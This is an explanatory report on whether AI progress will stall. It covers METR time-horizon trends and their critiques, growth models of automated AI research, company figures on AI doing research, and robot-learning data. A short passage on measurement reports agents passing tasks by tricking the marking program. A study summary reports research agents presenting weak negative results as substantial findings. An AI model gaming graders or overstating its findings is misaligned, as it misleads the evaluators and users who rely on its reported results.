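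On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. However, the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and few people could spend weeks on a task so that METR could time them.

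Errors in human completion times seem to affect the level of the trend more than its slope. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertain times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth is probably faster than the chart shows.

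Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is that a doubling of the time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI agents and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. They don't dispute the exponential trend, and when they scored each agent's ability without converting it to human time, the scores followed almost the same line. But the relationship between difficulty and human time may not hold for tasks of weeks or months. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere in that range, horizons could level off there while agents continued to improve.

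Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent may pass a task by tricking the program that marks it, a problem that also arises in reinforcement learning, and METR then has to decide whether the run counts. That decision can greatly change the measured horizon because success rates fall so gradually as tasks get longer. If an agent with the success curve implied by Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons honestly solved half the tasks of a certain length and passed another tenth by cheating, counting the cheating as success would roughly double its 50% horizon. That increase equals four months of real progress at the recent pace.

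### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that a curve which levels off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential one. They took the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025), and fitted this formula:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date, σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI, and γ is the ceiling. The other two parameters set the curve's steepness and timing. Growth is fastest at the turning point, where the horizon is half the ceiling, and slows after that. The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

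The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve, because it has an extra parameter and Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself. With squared errors, missing GPT-5's horizon by 20 minutes counts 25 times as much as missing GPT-4's by 4 minutes, although 4 minutes is about the whole of GPT-4's horizon. The most recent models therefore dominate the fit. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, so its exponential was bound to do worse on squared error in the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested each curve on the data used to fit it.

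METR also fitted an S-curve in its original study and put the turning point far in the future. With few data points, such a fit is weak evidence of where a ceiling lies. Ge and colleagues use their result mainly to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and regard continued exponential growth as plausible.

Read as a forecast, the simple S-curve failed within months. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours in the data Ge and colleagues used, so a turning point at that time implies a ceiling of roughly three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in their data and exceeded that ceiling on the same suite. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, far above the curve.

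Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from reasoning training, and gives each its own S-curve. The estimated turning points are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's November update and the faster rise in Anthropic's version of the ECI since October 2025 both suggest that the levelling hasn't happened. But only a few months have passed since the predicted bend, and the update relies partly on new tasks.

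Ge and colleagues also prove a more general result. If several technologies multiply each other's effects, and each follows an S-curve with a later turning point than the last, their product grows roughly exponentially until the final one turns. Progress that has been exponential so far could therefore plateau as soon as breakthroughs stop. The proof doesn't establish when that will happen, and Ge and colleagues explicitly leave the question to others.

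A milder forecast is a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post on the LessWrong forum, estimates that time horizons have recently grown tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Even threefold growth a year would make horizons 27 times as long in three years.

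### The OECD's stalled scenario against events

In the "Progress Stalls" scenario from Hobbs and colleagues, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete levels off at about four hours and stays there until 2030.

Measured at a 50% success rate, this level lasted only weeks. On METR's original task suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November, a month after Hobbs and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence and three months before they published. That estimate was weak evidence on its own, because its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then established beyond reasonable doubt that models had passed this level.

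Reliable performance advanced less smoothly. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 could handle tasks of 26 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 tasks of 27 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about an hour, though METR measured it on the newer suite. Before that result, in late 2025, someone looking only at this measure might have thought that agents had stalled.

These results refute the claim that software agents stopped improving in 2025, but have no bearing on whether agents will stop improving in 2027 or 2028. The scenario's verbal description has proved more accurate than its number. It describes agents completing work that would take people hours, but with substantial human help, which is still true of much everyday use.

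There is less evidence about agents outside software. Hobbs and colleagues report rapid improvement in operating a computer by sight, from a low starting point. In their scenarios, useful assistants for computer and web tasks appear by 2030 if progress merely slows, so dependable agents of this kind would also be evidence against a stall. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to computer use and self-driving, but with less detailed and often less robust data. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found little correlation in video understanding between the time people needed for a task and whether AI succeeded at it. Where that correlation is weak, a longer time horizon is poor evidence of a more capable agent. The rapid growth on software tasks therefore doesn't rule out a stall in computer use or web navigation.

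### From benchmark tasks to real work

Even in software, some critics doubt that time horizons apply to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do, because benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him on agents' level of ability. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. An agent with METR's 16-hour horizon should complete well over half of the tasks in each group.

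The same figures support Naam's case less well on the rate of progress. In March, agents succeeded 23% of the time on the shorter tasks and 13% on the longer ones. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had on the shorter ones, so the length they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. A logistic curve through these numbers implies between one and a half and three doublings, consistent with METR's trend. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Both findings could be correct, since he uses a shorter period and a stricter standard. If so, agents are attempting longer tasks with some success, but the work that people can hand over with little checking is growing more slowly.

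Judgement may be the models' weakest point. METR's November update included tasks without a clear right answer, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse on these than on coding. The models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of results can't show whether their judgement is improving.

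If it isn't, errors of judgement could act like the fixed 0.1% in the earlier example. The tasks agents can handle would get longer for several years as their other errors became rarer, then level off at the length where a typical task contains one decision they can't make. Short benchmark tasks would give little warning, because few of them contain such a decision.

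## AI systems doing AI research

AI research requires many judgement calls that are hard for agents, such as which idea deserves a week of computing time. If agents learned to make these calls well, they could do most of the work of designing, coding and testing their own successors. Each better model would then speed up research on the next. Many forecasts of explosive progress rely on this feedback loop.

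### How the feedback loop works

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to study innovation:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress, but λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β sets how fast ideas get harder to find.

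Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × R^λ / A^β. If research effort stays constant, growth slows as A rises, because the easier ideas have already been found. A then increases roughly in proportion to t^(1/β), where t is time, and never reaches a ceiling. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and efficiency is growing fast enough to triple in a year. If research effort then stopped growing, efficiency would reach 2.1 times its starting level after one year, 3.2 times after two and 4.3 times after three, compared with 27 times after three years if it had kept tripling annually.

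Developers therefore have to keep adding effort to maintain the same pace. In the long run, the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and the supply of chips have each roughly tripled every year, which implies that λ/β is about 1.

Once AI can do research, better software can add to research effort. When a model needs half as much compute to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. If AI does all the research and R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). When β is greater than λ, the extra AI researchers can't make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so progress slows, though it doesn't stop. When the two are equal, growth is exponential. When λ is greater, each improvement speeds up the next. With β at 1 and λ at 1.2, for example,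 the growth rate would rise by 15% every time A doubled. Under the formula, A would then reach infinity in a finite time, so something the formula leaves out would have to stop the growth.

### When research needs chips as well as researchers

One thing the formula leaves out is that researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, split research effort into research compute, K, and the thinking done by people or AI, L:

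R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how research effort changes when a developer adds AI researchers but no chips, with both inputs weighted equally.

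| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 4.3× |
| 1,000× | 2× | 266× |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double research effort. Progress would speed up once, then slow down as it does when research effort is constant. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips allows explosive growth only if ideas get easier to find (a negative β), which they consider fairly implausible.

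There are reasonable arguments for both high and low values of σ. A larger research team can design its experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, so labour can partly replace chips. But the team eventually needs chips to test its ideas in a large model. The change from LSTMs to transformers supports a low value of σ, because little of its benefit showed up in small experiments.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this means that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other, with σ at 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. These experiments became more expensive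 as frontier models grew, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They based this on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and they acknowledge that it amounts to assuming the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, where Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three, though the two sources may define training differently.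 Companies could get a better answer by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive.

A shortage of human labor can also slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI can do a greater volume of the tasks it has already mastered, but the human tasks then limit overall progress, so research keeps accelerating only if AI takes over more kinds of task. Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes a simple version of this problem. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and the remaining 20% took as long as before, research could go at most five times as fast. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

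### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

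Anthropic's index measures how the company divides its work, not how much faster the work goes. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would speed up only about 1.35-fold. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, since people have to supervise it. Anthropic based the index on internal messages and documents and used its own models to rate them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would make the figures easier to trust.

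In September, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. By November, according to Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, it acknowledged that the pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. A doubling is also METR's central estimate from its study of the company. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up that began in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. If the pace has doubled and that guess is right, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

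OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is hard to reconcile with the company's own estimate that in October its agents completed only 35% of internal research tasks of four to eight hours, so "well-defined" must exclude a lot of ordinary research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks of that length.

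Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September, cites OpenAI's data as evidence that AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process. He estimates that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but METR's November study has weakened that part of his case. He warned that he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

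OpenAI's use of compute suggests that it finds coding agents useful. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without knowing the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether agents now use most of that compute or very little.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI research give an agent a number to improve, such as a model's training speed, and agents do very well at this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they also went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 to saturating it 15 months later. But reproducing a result doesn't require deciding what is worth studying or when to give up on an idea.

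Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested those decisions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the model, chips for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

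The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like the original authors', but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

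The agents also made little use of good criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents usually responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the study.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software produced similar failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain the result. Both companies have since released stronger models, which Kirgis and colleagues had not tested.

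Other evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared research decisions by Claude with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic was testing its own product, and making a good decision is easier than keeping a project on course for six days. Still, if the trend is real, the weaknesses Kirgis and colleagues found may not last long.

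### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is a product of three effects:

(λ/β) × u × 6.5 > 1

Here λ/β is again the return to research effort. The unknown, u, is the proportional increase in research effort that AI provides when models gain one point on the ECI. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points models gain when effective compute rises by a factor of about 2.7. If λ/β is 1, u has to be at least 15%.

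Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the 15% threshold. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

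Cunningham and colleagues point out that the fourfold gain is very probably an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers, who weren't all AI researchers, found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% per point, which would make the loop roughly four to seven times too weak. This is close to Naam's estimate, so much of the disagreement over the strength of the loop may be about how much AI helps researchers.

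However, AI's contribution per point is probably rising, and an average can hide this. If the first eight points each raised productivity by 3% and the next eight by 15%, the average would be about 9%, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

AI could also speed up progress only temporarily. If λ/β is 1, a one-off doubling of research effort eventually makes A twice as high as it would otherwise have been. That adds about 4.5 ECI points, or roughly four months of progress at the current rate, and growth then returns to its old pace. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic would be temporary in the same way unless AI's contribution kept growing.

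A burst could also end because AI improves only some parts of the work. If training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, eliminating the compute needed for one of them would only halve the total. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures.

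### Why experts expect opposite outcomes

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research with participants from frontier AI companies, government and universities. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, or slower progress and a plateau at which AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

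The participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities:

- In an explosion, AI automates more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- In a fizzle, AI also automates more and more of it, but the discoveries aren't large enough to keep the process going, and capabilities level off early.
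- Under Amdahl's law, AI can't do certain tasks, and those tasks set the pace.
- In an expanding pie, AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

Only the fizzle scenario explicitly ends in an early plateau. It corresponds to β greater than λ in the growth formula, where progress keeps slowing but has no fixed ceiling. In the expanding pie scenario, progress could be very fast with people still at the centre.

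New evidence may not settle the argument between optimists and sceptics, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. In 2025, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect a sudden improvement once someone fixed them. When AI masters a new research task, the optimist expects faster progress on the rest. The sceptic may reply that AI has learned the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will soon run out of them.

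The same disagreement continued into November 2026. Noahpinion describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to advanced research problems in about three years. On this view, agents could become good at AI research just as suddenly. But a computer can check a proof, whereas finding out whether a research direction was a good one may take months and a lot of compute. Noahpinion also summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress has been costing more and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

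Forecasters have a poor record even on the easier parts of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions that AI's progress in engineering will stall early, but it doesn't show that experts underestimate AI's progress in choosing what to research.

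Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to directing research programmes. They knew of no benchmark for the last two stages, so clear evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. That argument is weak because an S-curve also shows no flattening in its early part.

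### What happens if automation fails

If agents never learned to do research on their own, AI progress would lose a possible accelerator, but people could continue to advance it, as they did until recently with little help from AI. The frontier gained more than 16 ECI points between March 2023 and December 2024, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the thinking in AI research before 2025, although they regard 2024 as a borderline case. Researchers would also keep the help they already get from existing models.

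However, human-led progress depended on rapid growth in staff and chips. The table below uses the growth formula to give a rough idea of what would happen without that growth. Its assumptions are that λ and β are both 1, that algorithmic efficiency is initially tripling each year, and that 6.5 ECI points still correspond to a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute.

| Research effort | Training compute | ECI gain over three years |
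|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | Quadruples each year | About 48 points |
| Constant | Quadruples each year | About 37 points |
| Triples each year | Constant | About 21 points |
| Constant | Constant | About 9 points |

The top row is slightly above the current trend of 42 to 45 points. If research effort stopped growing but training runs kept getting larger, the frontier would still advance by 37 points, far more than the 20 points in the earlier slowdown example. Failing to automate research would slow progress less than that, since companies could keep hiring people. Even if nothing grew, the gain would exceed the 5-point threshold for a plateau.

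The bottom row may be too optimistic, because some algorithmic improvements help only in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining methods improved only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. Starting from 1.5-fold growth, the bottom row would fall to about 5 points, at the edge of a plateau. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise A, which helps only until A reaches T. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too, however good the automated researchers were. But researchers may have favoured methods that suit large models because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without extra chips.

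Whether automation succeeds would therefore matter most if growth in chips or human staff had already slowed. Automated researchers could then make up for some of the lost growth, provided that they needed few extra chips for their experiments. If they needed many, a chip shortage would hold back both larger training runs and automated research. The appliedAI Institute counts a stall in automated research as a separate condition for a plateau, but in that case the chip shortage would cause both that stall and the one in model training.

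## Robots and physical work

A chip shortage would probably hurt robotics less than the other three drivers would, because the models that control robots are small and their scarcest input is recorded movement. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but hardly anyone had recorded the motor commands for folding a shirt or emptying a dishwasher, so robot developers have to produce most of their own data.

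### How a robot learns to move

The usual design for a general-purpose robot is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and returns motor commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They started with Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that could already relate images to text, and trained it further on recordings of robots at work. The training maximises the average of

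log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the series of movements in a recording, o is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors registered just beforehand, and C is the instruction. The model gives those movements the probability π(a | o, C). Training this way is close to pretraining on text, except that the model predicts the next second of movement instead of the next word.

On most of the company's robots, the model plans one second of movement at a time, in 50 small steps. The robot carries out the first 15 to 25 steps, and then the model plans again from new images. A command such as "clean the kitchen" is too vague, so a second model turns it into a smaller one, such as "open the fridge door".

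Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control. Ai and colleagues also used web data, first-person videos filmed by people, and recordings of earlier models, including their failures. Because copying failures would normally make a robot worse, the team labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, then asked the model for quality 5 and no mistakes at test time. Without the labels, the model did worse on every task in the comparison.

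### How much data robots need

The robotics company Generalist AI reports pretraining on more than 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 800 million hours to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. An hour of movement and an hour of reading aren't equivalent, but the roughly 3,000-fold difference gives some idea of how short robotics is of training data.

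More data helps. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) trained separate models on different amounts of data, then tested them on tasks unlike those in the training data. On one type of robot, the success rate rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of data to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. The improvement hadn't levelled off, although the best model still failed more than half the time.

Between the two largest datasets, success rose by about 22 percentage points per tenfold increase in data. At that rate, reaching 90% success would take about 4 million hours of data, or a year's work for 2,000 full-time operators. At the average rate across all four datasets, it would take about 75 million hours, or a year's work for 37,500 operators. Both estimates are crude, because success rates rarely rise in a straight line and the researchers didn't hold training compute constant. On these estimates,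 the cost of closing the gap with teleoperation alone could be anywhere from manageable to prohibitive.

Video of people working is much cheaper to collect than robot data. *EgoScale* (2026) tested 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it and found that prediction error fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of the number of hours. Lower error also went with better performance on real robots. On this trend, each equal gain takes ten times as much video as the last, so the paper's finding of no evidence of diminishing returns holds only on a logarithmic scale. *IronMind* (2026) reports a similar trend for humanoid hands up to 10,000 hours. But human video doesn't remove the need for robot data. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video started to help only once the dataset reached about 1,000 hours.

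Hours are also an imperfect measure of training data. *Physical AI* describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which robots coped better with unfamiliar surroundings when their training covered more rooms and objects. Extra demonstrations in rooms the dataset already covered soon stopped helping. *Mind to Hand* (2025) likewise found that repeated robot data loses value in much the same way as repeated text.

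*Physical AI* concludes that robotics still lacks a general scaling law and a dependable link between a model's loss and its success on real tasks. Developers can therefore expect more data to help, but they can't yet calculate how much they need for a robot that works in any home.

### Fine work and simulation

Small errors matter more in some jobs than in others. A robot can put a cup down a centimetre off target, but a plug has to line up with its socket. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested peg insertion, stacking and ball rolling, and found that the amount of data needed for a given success rate followed this formula:

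log N = a + b/(P − c)

N is the amount of training data, P is the error the task allows, and a, b and c are constants for the task. As P approaches c, N grows without limit. Suppose c is zero, and a robot needs 100 demonstrations for a tolerance of 5 mm and 1,000 for 2.5 mm. It would then need 100,000 for 1.25 mm and a billion for about 0.6 mm.

If this formula holds widely, collecting demonstrations won't be enough for the finest work. But the experiments used demonstrations from computer programs. People also rely heavily on touch for such jobs, and π0.7's inputs include camera images and the robot's joint positions but no readings from touch sensors. Better sensors, or a fixture that guides the part into place, could change the formula's constants.

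A simulated robot can attempt a task millions of times without breaking anything, but simulators never reproduce friction, weight and lighting exactly. A gripper that has learned how hard to squeeze a simulated cup may drop a real one. Developers reduce this problem by randomly varying such properties during training, so that the model can't depend on any particular value.

The appliedAI Institute considers transfer from simulation to real robots effectively solved for structured factory work, and cites success rates of about 99% at BMW and the battery maker CATL. Those figures are weak evidence, because a robot can succeed in a factory without having learned the job in simulation. The institute accepts that transfer works much less well in homes, hospitals and outdoors.

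Hobbs and colleagues suggest that AI could improve much faster at robotic tasks in simulation than in the real world. They project that, if recent trends continue, the length of tasks AI can complete with a simulated robotic arm will rise from a minute or two to two days by mid-2030, which is faster growth than they project for software. In the same scenario, the scores they give AI for physical manipulation and robotic intelligence rise by only one level.

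### Long tasks and hardware

Small errors add up over long tasks for robots, as they do for software agents. If tidying a kitchen takes 20 actions, a robot with 95% accuracy per action has only a 36% chance of finishing without a mistake, and it can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

Hardware improves more slowly than software. The appliedAI Institute reports that humanoid robots run for one to four hours on a charge, and that this run time grows by only 5% to 10% a year. At 10%, going from four hours to a full eight-hour shift would take more than seven years. Factories can work around this by swapping batteries or using three robots to cover one round-the-clock station. These workarounds make robots more expensive to use, but they don't stop robots from learning new tasks.

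The institute puts robot prices in 2026 at $30,000 to $150,000, falling by 20% to 30% a year. It also cites an analysis in which a factory robot pays for itself in about two months. This is hard to believe, since even a $30,000 robot would have to save $180,000 a year. A company can copy a software agent to thousands of computers overnight, but it has to build and deliver every robot, then repair it when joints, cables and grippers wear out.

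### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Robots have traditionally done best in the rooms where they trained. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in three homes that were absent from its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials per task. They report consistent success, but their score is roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that left half the dishes for the owner to move would still get about 50%.

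The model's training data included only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of its examples came from elsewhere, such as other types of robot and the web. To test how much the variety of locations matters, Black and colleagues trained versions on data from 3 to 104 locations while keeping the number of unique samples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a model trained on data from the test homes themselves. Versions trained without the data from other sources did significantly worse. The shortage of robot data may therefore be less severe than the 400 hours would make it seem, because a new robot doesn't have to learn everything from its own experience.

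A year later, Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. It followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors did. It also folded T-shirts on a pair of large industrial arms for which the team had no laundry data. These arms are longer and heavier than most in the training data and need a different way of handling the cloth. The model did as well as expert human operators on their first attempts with the same arms.

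The model still needed some help with new tasks. To load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it first needed a person to talk it through each step. The team could then use those instructions to train a version that generated its own.

Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests on its own models, so independent trials might give less favourable results. But the robots' range increased noticeably within a year. This is evidence against a stall in robot learning, though it doesn't show that such a robot could work unsupervised in a house all day.

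### Robots in factories and warehouses

Robots are already common where companies can arrange the workplace around them. Amazon said in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Many of its robots carry shelves across floors closed to people, which takes far less general ability than clearing a table.

Humanoids are much rarer. The appliedAI Institute estimates that manufacturers shipped 10,000 to 15,000 of them in 2025, about 70% from China. The institute ranks the Chinese company AgiBot first in the world, with 5,100 units and 39% of the market, but also says that AgiBot's rival Unitree shipped more than 5,500 robots. It describes AgiBot's units as ordered, so the two figures may count different things. Shipments also include robots that end up in research laboratories or on display. Company targets, such as XPeng's ambition to make a million humanoids by 2030, are weaker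 evidence than shipments.

In November 2025, the company Figure reported on the best-known factory deployment of humanoids, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg. Its robots did a single repeated job, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. The institute calls these "unique parts", which makes the work sound more varied than it was. It also reports accuracy of over 99%, but even a 1% error rate would have meant 900 badly placed parts. According to Figure, hardware failed most often in the forearm, which packs motors and moving cables into a small space. The deployment shows that a humanoid can do useful factory work for months, but it gives little evidence of how many different jobs one robot can do.

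### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars seemed almost ready for years. Google started its project in 2009, but its successor, Waymo, didn't open fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Its rival Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business a year later. Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025.

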